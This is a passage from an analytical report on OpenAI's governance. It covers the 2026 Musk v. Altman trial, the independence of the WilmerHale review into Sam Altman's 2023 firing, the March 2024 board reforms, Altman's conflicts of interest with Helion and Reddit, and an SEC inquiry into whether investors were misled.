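The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Taylor was among the witnesses, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He could have said under oath whether WilmerHale wrote anything down and which directors heard its findings. But the judge had barred OpenAI's side from describing the investigation, and Musk's side, which had asked her to exclude it, had little reason to bring it up. Sutskever's brief deposition answers appear to be the most direct public sworn testimony about the review.

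Toner told jurors that the firing began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. She said the decision resulted from a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty and candour, rather than any single act, according to live coverage by Robertson and Lopatto (2026). She had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, which she said did not surprise her because she was used to the board not being very well informed. Murati testified by video that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth, Bloomberg Government reported. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) noted that these criticisms were not new.

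Altman testified that his removal was an "incredible betrayal" that took him completely by surprise, and that the board gave him little explanation beyond claiming he had been less than forthcoming (Quartz, 2026). When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman first said "I believe so" and then changed his answer to yes.

Both sides' testimony is compatible with the summary. Toner testified that directors had gradually stopped believing Altman, and Altman testified that the board fired him without a hearing. They disagreed about whether he deserved the directors' distrust, which the summary does not resolve.

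Farrow's interview helps explain why these details took so long to become public. He said the directors had received what some of them now regard as bad legal advice. They reduced their case to a line about candour and stopped taking calls. Even Microsoft's Satya Nadella could not find out what had happened. Some investors who had fought for Altman's return later told Farrow that they would have worried more if they had known the full claims. They may be judging themselves kindly in hindsight, since they also had money at stake. Still, the directors already had the memo that weekend, and only a small group had read it.

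### A verdict on the deadline

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

Musk lost because he missed the legal deadline for suing, so the verdict is not evidence of whether Altman was honest with the prior board. Even if Musk had sued in time, the jury would have been deciding whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity and enriched themselves. It could have decided that without deciding whether Altman had misled Toner about a safety review or whether WilmerHale had investigated him properly.

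Musk had also asked for Altman's removal from OpenAI's board. If he had won, Gonzalez Rogers might have had to consider whether Altman was fit to serve as a director, and the evidence from 2023 would have been hard to avoid. She did not reach that question because of the deadline.

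## Was the review independent?

No court has decided whether the WilmerHale review was independent, because the judge in *Musk v. Altman* kept that argument out of the trial. The public evidence suggests that the investigation was real but that Bret Taylor and Larry Summers were badly placed to oversee it. Neither had taken part in the firing, and their lawyers interviewed the people who accused Altman of dishonesty. But both had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and confirming that deal was much easier for them than undoing it.

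A review can be independent in some respects but not others. Its overseers may be free of the chief executive's influence but ask a question too narrow to hurt him. Even good lawyers with a wide mandate will learn little if witnesses are afraid to talk.

### Overseers with a stake in the outcome

The day after the deal, Fortune wrote that Altman had "secured a more favorable board". A week later, nine days before the committee hired WilmerHale, Taylor told staff that the board was "thrilled that Sam, Mira and Greg are back together leading the company". In the same post, Altman wrote that the new directors would oversee an independent review, improve the company's governance and recruit more directors. He added that he looked forward to "working closely with them" on these steps.

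Taylor's saying he was thrilled doesn't prove that he had made up his mind about Altman's honesty, since a new chair might well say that to calm a frightened company. But it did make dismissing Altman harder, because Taylor would have had to explain to the same staff why he was removing the man he had welcomed. Altman's sentence is odder, because the subject of an inquiry should keep well away from the people running it. Altman may have been thinking only of recruitment and governance, and there is no evidence that he worked with Taylor and Summers on the review.

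Delaware judges assess a committee's independence mainly by looking for ties of money or friendship. Few such ties have become public in this case. The Associated Press reported that Taylor's startup, Sierra, and Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, both operated chatbots that relied partly on OpenAI's technology. It mentioned no similar link for Summers. Sierra had a reason to want OpenAI to survive, but OpenAI could have kept supplying it under another chief executive. The tie would matter more if Taylor thought that dismissing Altman again would break up OpenAI, which was a reasonable fear after the staff revolt.

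The fear that OpenAI would be destroyed was probably a bigger threat to the committee's independence than any business tie. Ilya Sutskever, whose memo to the directors had accused Altman of lying, testified in May 2026 that he later signed the letter supporting Altman's reinstatement to try to save the company from destruction, according to Fortune (2026). Taylor and Summers could have backed Altman for the same reason, whatever they learned about his honesty. They had to stabilise OpenAI and also judge the man whose dismissal had nearly wrecked it. Anyone who took over the board that week would have faced the same conflict, including people Altman disliked.

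Other facts support the committee's independence. Taylor and Summers had not voted on the firing. The departing directors had insisted on an investigation and, by the two men's account, had asked them to serve. In a post that Robison quoted, Helen Toner wished "the incoming board of Adam, Bret, and Larry all the best". The board also left D'Angelo off the committee, where he would have been judging his own vote, although Altman had named him among the directors who would oversee the review.

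Mowshowitz called the investigation "mostly fake", but he came to believe that Altman could have lost and had good reason to worry while it was going on, because nobody could be sure what evidence would turn up. If the inquiry was serious, Taylor and Summers had good reason to hide that.

### The firm and its client

WilmerHale needed a success when it took the job. The firm had coached two university presidents for a congressional hearing, and they had just become the centre of a public controversy. Bloomberg Law presented the OpenAI work as a test for the firm. In that article, Simon Gaugush, a lawyer at another firm, said the probe "feels more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees (Carlton Fields' *Simon Gaugush Quoted in Bloomberg Law*). He said this before there were any findings, so his remark is about the client's motives and not the quality of the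 lawyers' work. The controversy also gave WilmerHale a reason to be careful, because another embarrassment would have hurt it.

When OpenAI announced its choice of WilmerHale, and again when it published the summary, it did not say whether the firm had previously worked for OpenAI, Altman or Microsoft. In the El Pollo Loco case, the committee's law firm had not previously worked for the company, which counted in the committee's favour.

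WilmerHale has also worked for a client that gave up control over the firm's report. In 2020 the firm investigated sexual misconduct allegations against a former University of Michigan provost. The university's *Statement of the Board of Regents* says that the board had received the firm's "extensive report" that day, "along with the public". The regents therefore had no chance to soften the findings or choose which ones to release. A public university facing such allegations had stronger reasons to be open than OpenAI did. Still, the case shows that WilmerHale will work on these terms, so the client probably chose to keep the OpenAI review secret.

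### Was the question too narrow?

Just before the summary came out, the pseudonymous writer Gwern reported being told that the investigation was "narrowly scoped to the firing", and concluded that it had probably never been likely to produce grounds for removing Altman. Mowshowitz reprinted Gwern's comment.

Gwern did not name a source, but OpenAI confirmed the claim about scope the next day. Gwern's conclusion is less convincing. The directors had fired Altman for a lack of candour, so the lawyers could hardly review the firing without examining his candour. They also looked at issues they had identified themselves, and the committee said it had given them the "resources and authority necessary to conduct a comprehensive review". If they had found fraud, the published mandate would not have stopped them from reporting it.

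The mandate made it easy to leave out matters that had played no part in the firing. During the review, for example, the press reported that Altman was trying to raise as much as $7 trillion for chips and electricity, which Mowshowitz thought went directly against OpenAI's mission. WilmerHale would have had to consider the plan if it had been asked whether Altman should run OpenAI, but it could leave the plan out of an inquiry into the events of November. OpenAI has not said whether the firm considered it.

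Gwern also forecast an 85 percent chance that Altman would still be chief executive on 1 June and the same chance that no full report would come out. Both forecasts came true, but this is weak evidence of a whitewash because a fair review could easily have ended the same way.

OpenAI did a poor job of looking neutral during the investigation. The technology journalist Eric Newcomer, whom Gwern quoted, found it strange that OpenAI's communications staff were making "very pro Altman statements" while it was under way. Those staff worked for Altman, so they may have been doing their usual job, but the board could have told them to stay quiet. When the results came out, Altman and Taylor sat side by side to brief reporters, according to a Washington Post passage that Mowshowitz reprinted. None of this shows that anyone pressured WilmerHale, but an employee deciding how much to tell the lawyers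 could see that the company was backing Altman.

### Could witnesses speak freely?

The Washington Post reported on 8 March 2024 that WilmerHale had offered witnesses no confidentiality, citing one person familiar with the investigation whom the firm had interviewed. This is a first-hand account in a careful newspaper, but its single unnamed source may have known only about their own interview. Gwern had made the same claim slightly earlier, also citing someone unnamed. Both reports may have come from the same person, so they can't count as two confirmations. OpenAI's summary of the review did not mention confidentiality.

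It is also unclear what kind of secrecy the Post's source wanted. If the source wanted secrecy from the committee itself, the same complaint could be made about almost any company inquiry. The complaint is much more serious if nobody offered to keep the witness's name from Altman, which Taylor and Summers could have arranged with a single instruction. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors on 8 March, after the review had ended. A hotline in December would have let nervous employees contact the board without giving their names.

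Employees had reasons to be careful about what they said. Altman was their boss again, and many of them owned equity whose value depended on the company's stability. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher whose posts Mowshowitz reprinted, said he knew people who had worked with Altman and that people were often afraid to talk openly about his dishonesty. His account is second-hand, but there is better evidence about OpenAI's exit terms. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a release that barred them from criticising the company. Senator Charles Grassley later asked OpenAI for records of employees' requests to disclose information to federal authorities. The exit terms gave employees who might leave another reason to avoid a conflict with the company, though they did not stop anyone from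 answering its lawyers.

In March 2024, while she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati told her team that she and Altman had "a strong and productive partnership" and that she was looking forward to getting the review done. After leaving the company, she was far more critical of him in her testimony at the 2026 trial. She may have told WilmerHale in private everything she later said under oath, and a partnership can be productive even if one partner sometimes lies. But the contrast suggests that the lawyers needed to make it safe for current employees to be frank.

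There is no public evidence that OpenAI punished anyone for talking to WilmerHale. Fear of speaking up has come up again in a separate dispute. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a breach of trust.

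The former directors had no jobs at OpenAI to lose, and they talked to WilmerHale. If current employees held back, the firm would have heard the worst accusations mainly from people who needed to justify the firing. It could then easily have seen the dispute as a quarrel between Altman and four directors, even though some of the complaints had come from his own senior staff.

### What Toner and McCauley said

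Toner and Tasha McCauley responded to the summary the day it came out. In a joint statement, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full, they wrote that OpenAI's structure let the board put the mission above everything else, "including business interests". They called accountability "paramount" for a company building a technology as powerful as AGI, and hoped the new board would hold OpenAI to its mission. They also repeated publicly what they had told the investigators about deception and manipulation.

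Mowshowitz took this to mean that the two women thought the investigation had not done its job, but their statement is more guarded than that. They did not criticise WilmerHale or dispute any finding, and they wished the new board success. But they did not endorse the result, and they repeated part of their evidence, which drew attention to an accusation that the summary had not answered.

They were blunter in an article for The Economist on 26 May, arguing that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves and that governments had to regulate them. According to Business Insider, they stood by their decision to remove Altman and cited what senior leaders at the company had told them. They thought his return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff were bad signs for OpenAI's experiment in self-governance.

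Two days later, The TED AI Show podcast released an interview with Toner, which she described as her first long one since the investigation closed. According to Fortune, she said that for years Altman had been withholding information from the board, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She also accused him of misleading the directors more than once about OpenAI's safety processes.

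Toner was not a neutral witness. She had voted to fire Altman and had lost her seat as a result. Before that, Altman had reportedly complained about a paper she co-wrote, which criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised its rival Anthropic's. Any resentment she felt doesn't make her claims false, and several of them would have been easy to check against emails and board papers. WilmerHale might have checked them and found her wrong. An independent review did not have to agree with her, but to settle the dispute in public, it had to say whether Altman had misled the board.

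### The reply from Taylor and Summers

Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist on 30 May, "We do not accept the claims made by Ms Toner and Ms McCauley" (quoted in Benzinga's *Larry Summers, Bret Taylor Defend Sam Altman As 'Highly Forthcoming'*). *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reported that OpenAI's board did agree that AI needed effective regulation and pointed to its talks with government officials. That same week the company had set up a safety and security committee led by directors.

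The two directors could defend the review by pointing out that an outside firm carried it out and that both women contributed to it. These are good answers to the charge that the directors heard only Altman's side. But Toner had accused Altman of lying, and the directors cited no finding that he had told the prior board the truth.

The overseers were also vouching for their own work, so readers who doubted them had little reason to believe them. Those readers would have learned more from the written instructions given to WilmerHale, which OpenAI could have published without revealing what any witness had said.

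### An oddly lukewarm verdict on Altman

Two directors determined to protect Altman could have published a summary much kinder to him. Semafor's *Sam Altman reinstated to OpenAI board* (2024) reported that the investigation had found no wrongdoing, but OpenAI's summary contains no such statement and partly vindicates the prior board. Taylor even said the former directors had acted in good faith. Marcus later defended them too, arguing that they had shown good faith by giving up their seats and restoring Altman when the company was about to collapse.

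OpenAI would have gained a lot from saying that Altman had been honest with the board, but it published no such statement. The lawyers may not have supported one, or the committee may have expected the former directors to contradict it. Either explanation suggests that the evidence limited what OpenAI could publish, which is a point in the review's favour.

Mowshowitz was more cynical. He thought the summary cleared the old board in theory, faulted it in practice and let everybody move on. That would have suited a company that wanted the argument to end. The published text fits both his explanation and the more generous one.

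### Problems most company inquiries share

Some of the complaints about OpenAI's review would apply to almost any inquiry that an organisation runs into its own leader. In late 2022, Stanford University faced press reports about the accuracy of research papers co-authored by its president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne. *Statement from Jerry Yang, chair of the Stanford University Board of Trustees* announced a special committee of five sitting trustees, including Yang. All five already governed the university alongside the president they were examining, so they were closer to him than Taylor and Summers had been to Altman before November 2023.

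Yet Stanford's inquiry is easier to trust than OpenAI's. Unlike OpenAI, Stanford had not just rehired the person under review to stop a revolt. An outside lawyer, Mark Filip of Kirkland & Ellis, worked with a panel of scientists who could judge Tessier-Lavigne's research. Yang and the other trustees released the resulting report, and Tessier-Lavigne gave up the presidency.

The main criticisms of OpenAI's review differ in how good the evidence is and in how unusual the problem was.

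| Criticism | Evidence | Would it fit most company inquiries? |
|---|---|---|
| The overseers joined the board in the deal that restored Altman | OpenAI's announcements and trial exhibits | No |
| Taylor welcomed Altman back before the review began | Taylor's message to staff | No |
| The mandate covered the firing, not Altman's fitness to lead | OpenAI's summary | Partly, since many mandates are narrow |
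| The client paid the lawyers and decided what to publish | OpenAI's summary | Yes |
| WilmerHale offered witnesses no confidentiality | One unnamed interviewee in The Washington Post | Partly, since lawyers can't normally keep secrets from their client |
| Staff were afraid to speak against Altman | Second-hand accounts | Yes, if the chief executive is still in charge |
| The lawyers never wrote a report | Farrow's reporting, consistent with OpenAI's summary | No, at least for a dispute this prominent |

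### What a more independent review would have needed

In theory, the board should have kept Altman out of the job until the lawyers finished their review, but in November 2023 that would probably have restarted the revolt. The board could still have called his return provisional and promised to decide after the review whether to keep him. Some employees and investors would have disliked even that.

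The committee also needed someone with no stake in the settlement. A retired judge acceptable to both Altman and the departing directors could have supervised the lawyers without joining the board. Taylor and Summers would still have made the final decision about Altman, but the judge would have decided when the investigation was complete.

At the start, OpenAI could have published the questions it wanted the lawyers to answer, including whether Altman had misled the directors and about what. It could have issued a written ban on retaliation against witnesses, let employees give evidence without the committee or Altman learning their names, and paid for separate lawyers for those who wanted advice. Altman and his communications staff should have had no part in announcing the results.

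Finally, the lawyers needed to write down their findings for someone other than the client. They could have released a report to the board and the public at the same time, as in Michigan, or given one to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had the power to enforce the nonprofit's duties. Either option would have put OpenAI's privilege at some risk just as Musk was suing, though releasing only a factual chronology would have reduced that risk.

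Asking clearly whether Altman had been honest, and publishing the answer, would have helped more than having different people oversee the review. Enron's committee had a weak claim to independence, but outsiders could still check its report against the evidence.

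## What did the March 2024 reforms change, and how did Altman rejoin the board?

On 8 March 2024, OpenAI released a summary of WilmerHale's findings and announced four governance changes. The board adopted corporate governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up new committees and promised an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Sam Altman also rejoined the board. OpenAI has since published its rules for reporting concerns, but not its conflict-of-interest policy. That policy matters because Altman has more than $2 billion invested in companies that have done business with OpenAI.

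### Guidelines for the board's own work

Corporate governance guidelines are the rules a board sets for itself. They typically cover what information directors can expect from executives and how the board evaluates the chief executive and plans for a successor. Companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange must publish theirs, but OpenAI is not listed and does not appear to have done so.

Such rules might have helped the prior board. Helen Toner testified that the board fired Altman partly because he resisted oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). After OpenAI released GPT-4, she learned that Microsoft had put out a version without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies had created to review risky models (Local News Matters, 2026). Guidelines could require executives to tell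 directors about a lapse like that within days. They could also require an outside lawyer to check serious complaints about the chief executive before the board votes, which would address WilmerHale's criticism that the directors acted without a full inquiry.

OpenAI has not said whether its guidelines include either rule. It had already become less open about such documents. Since its founding, OpenAI had told the tax authorities that anyone could see its governing documents and conflict-of-interest rules. When reporters asked for them in December 2023, OpenAI said its policy had changed and provided only a narrow financial statement, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024). The new board was in place by then, though the policy may have changed earlier.

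### New committees

The only new committee that OpenAI named in March 2024 was "Mission & Strategy", created to advance the company's core mission. According to Ilya Sutskever, directors and executives had argued during the weekend after Altman's firing about whether destroying the company could be consistent with that mission. A committee that had considered this question before the crisis might have given the prior board a clearer position. OpenAI does not appear to have published the committee's membership or decisions, so its influence is unknown.

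More is known about the audit committee, mostly because of Altman's investments. Audit committees usually oversee a company's accounts. OpenAI's was also supposed to review potential conflicts of interest involving directors and officers, including Altman, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in a letter to him from the House Oversight Committee (2026). OpenAI had not disclosed how the committee worked.

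Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that when current and former employees called for better whistleblower protection in June 2024, OpenAI pointed to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to its new hotline.

### The hotline

In 2023, many of the complaints about Altman reached the independent directors second-hand, through Sutskever's memo. An anonymous hotline would let employees report what they had seen themselves.

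OpenAI opened its hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's staff agreements could have penalised employees for raising concerns with federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. In October, OpenAI (2024) published its Raising Concerns Policy, which sets out how staff can report misconduct. The company has since told employees that they have the right to report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's attorney general, and that it prohibits retaliation.

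OpenAI later expanded the policy. The expanded version has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns, which is useful because an engineer can have safety concerns about a product even if nobody has broken a rule. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, had reviewed the 2024 text with outside experts and sent its criticisms to OpenAI's leadership. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

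The hotline is therefore the best documented of the four reforms, but much less is known about its use. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many reports the hotline receives, how many concern senior executives, or what happens to those reports. When it announced the hotline, OpenAI did not say whether reports would go to directors or to managers, a distinction that could matter more than anonymity for a complaint about Altman.

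### Altman's return to the board

OpenAI announced Altman's return to the board in one sentence, which said he would rejoin "as CEO". The wording suggests he got the seat because he was chief executive. The board had just expressed full confidence in his leadership, which is a reason to keep him as chief executive, but OpenAI gave no separate reason for making him a director.

OpenAI may have thought that Altman's return to the board needed no explanation. At almost every large American company the chief executive sits on the board, and at many the same person chairs it. This lets directors question the person who knows the business best and must carry out their decisions. Charities vary more, and many let their chief executive attend meetings without a vote. Altman rejoined the board of a charity that controlled a very large business, so OpenAI could have followed either custom.

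As a director, Altman could again expect notice of meetings, see board papers and vote. Under the 2017 bylaws, directors elected other directors, so he also regained a say in who would supervise him. If those rules still applied, his vote did not make it harder to dismiss him, because a majority was four votes whether the board had six members without him or seven with him.

The harder problem is how the board can discuss Altman in his absence. Boards usually hold part of a meeting without executives, and when they do this regularly, nobody has to explain why. If a board doesn't, calling a special session about the chief executive can itself start a crisis. However, Altman's board seat did not prevent his firing in November 2023, and the staff revolt did far more than his vote to protect his job.

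Altman testified in May 2026 that he had agreed to return only if the old board left and OpenAI appointed a stable new one that "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Elon Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out that Altman was chief executive of both the nonprofit and the business it oversees, and asked whether he could fire himself. Altman eventually answered that he had "no present intent of doing so". The question was slightly misleading because the other directors would decide whether to fire him, but they would be judging a colleague who sits on the board with them and controls much of what they learn about the company.

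Greg Brockman did not get his seat back, although the new board had declared its confidence in both him and Altman. OpenAI did not explain the difference. The simplest explanation is that the board wanted only one executive among its members, which is common at large companies. Before the firing, Brockman had chaired the board while reporting to Altman. Leaving him off ended that awkward arrangement and arguably changed the board's independence more than any of the four announced measures.

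### A stronger policy on conflicts of interest

A conflict-of-interest policy determines which outside interests executives and directors must declare, and who makes the decisions when the organisation deals with a company that one of them partly owns. Under Delaware law, the conflict is generally not grounds for challenging such a deal, even if the part-owner gains from it, as long as directors with no stake in the deal know the important facts and approve it in good faith.

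Some of the directors who fired Altman were uneasy about how little they knew of his startup investments, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). Some felt they could not work out how he might gain from deals he was pursuing for OpenAI. The House Oversight Committee described these concerns as the reason the board wanted Altman out. The prior board never said so publicly, and the wider complaint about his candour is a better-supported explanation.

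The new board tightened the conflict-of-interest policy, but the details never became public. The best evidence of how it works comes from the deals, which Altman had to describe under oath.

### Helion, from interest to recusal

Helion Energy, in Everett, Washington, is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, which no company has yet shown to be commercially viable. Altman became its chairman in 2015 and personally invested $375 million in 2021. According to GeekWire, he owned roughly a third of the company by late 2025, a stake worth about $1.65 billion.

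Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, a former director, told the jury about a proposal for OpenAI to buy a large amount of energy from Helion. She said the board knew Altman and Brockman both had a financial interest, and that neither voted on the proposal. Her testimony on this point is more believable because she is close to Musk, yet it helps Altman.

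She was still uneasy. Local News Matters reported that she called the proposal a "major bet on a speculative technology" and said it was unlike the other deals the board had considered. Her unease points to a weakness in recusal. Altman could stay out of the vote, but he had already brought the idea to the board and recommended it. Directors who knew little about fusion would naturally listen to their chief executive, who would profit if they agreed.

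OpenAI and Helion signed their first agreement in 2024. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. When Molo asked what this meant in practice, Altman said his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". He added that OpenAI had never bought power from Helion and that the agreement gave it an opportunity to do so later. Reports of the trial give the year of the agreement but not the month, so it is unclear whether the stronger policy was already in force.

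By March 2026, OpenAI and Helion were discussing a much larger deal. The reported terms would guarantee OpenAI 12.5 percent of Helion's production, starting with 5 gigawatts by 2030 and rising to 50 by 2035, about as much as 50 large nuclear reactors generate. Altman said he left Helion's board because holding both roles had become untenable, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026). He had owed each company a duty to seek good terms for it. Leaving Helion's board ended that conflict, but he kept his Helion shares. In a post quoted in Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*, he wrote that he would "still be recused from negotiations", which goes further than the recusal he later described in court. He also testified that he knew of a second agreement that March but not its details, which is consistent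 with his having stayed out of the talks.

A Wall Street Journal report in April 2026 described a more serious problem. Altman had earlier proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. His one-third stake would have been worth nearly $12 billion, so on paper he would have gained far more than OpenAI was investing. According to passages the House Oversight Committee quoted, some employees avoided an internal chat channel about the deal because they worried their words might end up in court.

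OpenAI refused to make the investment but took rights to buy Helion's electricity, according to *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), a summary of the Journal's article by the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. If that is right, the refusal is the best evidence that someone at OpenAI could say no to Altman about his own investments. It is unclear whether the audit committee, the full board or executives made the decision.

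The refusal looks sensible in hindsight. That June, outside investors valued Helion at $15.5 billion, less than half the price in Altman's reported proposal (Mathur, 2026, *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*). That was still nearly triple its January 2025 valuation, and the value of Altman's stake presumably rose too. According to the Journal, Helion had used the electricity agreement to attract investors. But it had also reported progress with its test machine, and data centres were driving up demand for power, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from OpenAI.

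### Reddit and the other companies

OpenAI's May 2024 content agreement with Reddit is a clearer test of the new policy, because it came about two months after the board announced its reforms. Altman's Reddit shares were worth more than $600 million when Reddit went public that year. He still took part in the negotiations, which Molo called an "obvious conflict".

Altman answered that other people from OpenAI were in the room and that the board would approve any final terms. Reuters reported that he called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". He also said the agreement had come out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the background best.

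If his account is accurate, the directors knew about the conflict and chose to manage it, which is better than not knowing. But "recusal" is a generous word when the person with the conflict helps negotiate. Much of a deal's value depends on what each side offers before the board sees it, and directors who review the final terms may never learn that better terms were possible.

Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies, including Helion and Reddit. Altman also held $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-ageing drugs. His stake in the chipmaker Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million, although Cerebras had a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI. A sensible policy would require him to disclose both large and small stakes but treat Helion much more strictly, because a stake of that size could plausibly affect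 his judgment.

The list did not cover every possible conflict. According to the Journal, Altman approached the rocket company Stoke Space in summer 2025 about working with OpenAI on data centres in space. His family office had invested in Stoke. Some OpenAI employees and directors were unaware of his Helion and Stoke proposals or uncomfortable with them, according to Shopifreaks. A director's lack of knowledge would not prove that Altman broke the policy, since he might have told only the audit committee. He had left the board of the nuclear company Oklo in April 2025 so that it could pursue deals with OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*.

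### Answers from Altman and the board

Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and had recused himself when appropriate. Tech Brew reported that his lawyers accused Molo of presenting "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". Bret Taylor, the board's chair, has defended him, and Helion said that he had recused himself from its potential deal with OpenAI. The public evidence mostly supports Altman's claim of disclosure, at least for Helion and Reddit. It also suggests that the board had a process for approving such deals and that OpenAI turned down at least one of Altman's proposals.

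The evidence is less reassuring about Altman's influence before any vote. He told the court that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and until March 2026 he did so while chairing a company that hoped to sell energy. Recusing himself from one contract did not stop him from shaping OpenAI's view of how much power it needed or whether fusion was a promising source.

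Altman's absence from the talks also leaves the work to people who report to him. Brockman, the most obvious substitute, has backed Helion himself. The House committee wrote that he also held a percentage of Altman's family fund and stakes in two startups that Altman had backed. More junior employees would be bargaining over the value of their boss's investment. The directors could hire an outside negotiator who reports only to them, but OpenAI has not said whether they did.

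Altman's unusual pay arrangements make the problem worse. Most chief executives of companies this large own a lot of their employer's stock, so they lose money if the company overpays a supplier. According to Bloomberg Government, Altman's only stake in OpenAI is an indirect one through the startup investor Y Combinator. If OpenAI overpaid Helion, he would probably gain more as a Helion shareholder than he lost through Y Combinator. The board therefore can't rely on his own finances to discourage such a deal, though this doesn't mean he would want one.

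In May 2026 the House committee's chairman, James Comer, asked OpenAI for a briefing on the audit committee and for all the company's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, with a deadline of 22 May. OpenAI's planned sale of shares to the public may reveal more, because US rules require a company like OpenAI to describe, before it sells shares, its significant deals with businesses in which its executives have a material interest, and its policy for approving those deals. OpenAI had filed confidentially with the SEC for the sale by the end of June, and Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected this to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's portfolio.

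## Did regulators investigate whether investors were misled?

On 28 February 2024, nine days before OpenAI published its summary of the WilmerHale review, The Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC, the US securities regulator, was investigating whether anyone had misled OpenAI's investors. As of early December 2026, there was no public report that the SEC had brought charges or closed the case. Members of Congress and state attorneys general have since asked their own questions, mostly about OpenAI's agreements with its staff and Sam Altman's investments.

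### What The Wall Street Journal reported

According to the Journal's article, as reposted by OODA Loop, the SEC sent OpenAI a subpoena in December 2023, the month after the firing. SEC officials in New York were examining Altman's internal communications. They wanted internal records from current and former OpenAI officials and directors, and had asked some senior officials to preserve documents.

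The Journal did not name its sources, and other newsrooms repeated the story without confirming it. Bloomberg Law's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024) and FOX Business' *SEC reportedly investigating OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s communications* both credited the Journal. Reuters did too, and got no immediate response from OpenAI, the SEC or Microsoft (Shetti, *US SEC investigating if OpenAI investors were misled, WSJ reports*). The story is probably broadly right, because the Journal had several sources and the SEC had an obvious reason to take an interest after OpenAI's board publicly accused Altman of a lack of candour.

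Some of the same sources played down the inquiry as a predictable response to the prior board's statement. One said the SEC had not identified any specific statement by Altman as misleading. If so, in February 2024 the SEC was still trying to determine whether investors had been misled.

It is also unclear whom the SEC suspected. Its interest in Altman's messages suggests it was looking at what he had told investors. GZERO Media's *OpenAI's Altman incident under investigation* instead described an inquiry into whether OpenAI had misled investors in firing him, which would involve the directors' conduct too.

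### How an SEC investigation proceeds

SEC staff can request documents informally, but they need a formal order of investigation to issue subpoenas. The December subpoena therefore suggests that the inquiry was already formal. A formal order does not require proof that anyone broke the law.

The staff then collect documents and question witnesses under oath. If they find too little evidence, they close the case. If they plan to recommend charges, they normally send the people concerned a "Wells notice", which sets out the likely charges and offers a chance to dispute them. The SEC's commissioners vote on whether to bring charges, and many cases end in a settlement.

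The SEC can bring only civil cases. It can seek fines, repayment of profits and a ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company. The Justice Department decides whether to bring criminal charges. The Journal described the OpenAI inquiry as civil and noted that the SEC often closes investigations without accusing anyone.

### Why the law covers a private company

The main federal rule against misleading investors is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It bans false or misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of any security, whether or not it trades on an exchange. In 2018, for example, the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, with deceiving investors who had put in more than $700 million.

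People who sell indirect stakes in OpenAI can also face fraud charges. InvestmentNews' *SEC accuses fund advisor of defrauding SpaceX, OpenAI investors* (2026) reported that the SEC had accused a New York firm, Meyer Global Management, of taking at least $1.27 million from private funds. *OpenAI, SpaceX investor funds went to strip clubs* (Gerut, 2026) described how the SEC believed the money was spent. The SEC did not accuse OpenAI of anything in that case.

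To win a case over a misleading statement under Rule 10b-5, the SEC has to prove three main things:

- Someone made a statement that was false or left out facts needed to keep it from misleading people, and the matter was material. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.
- The speaker intended to deceive or, in most courts, was extremely reckless about the truth. An honest mistake is not enough.
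- The statement was connected to buying or selling a security.

Unlike a private investor who sues, the SEC does not have to show that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. A different law, the Securities Act of 1933, also lets it bring some cases over merely careless statements used to sell securities.

### Why a lack of candour is not enough

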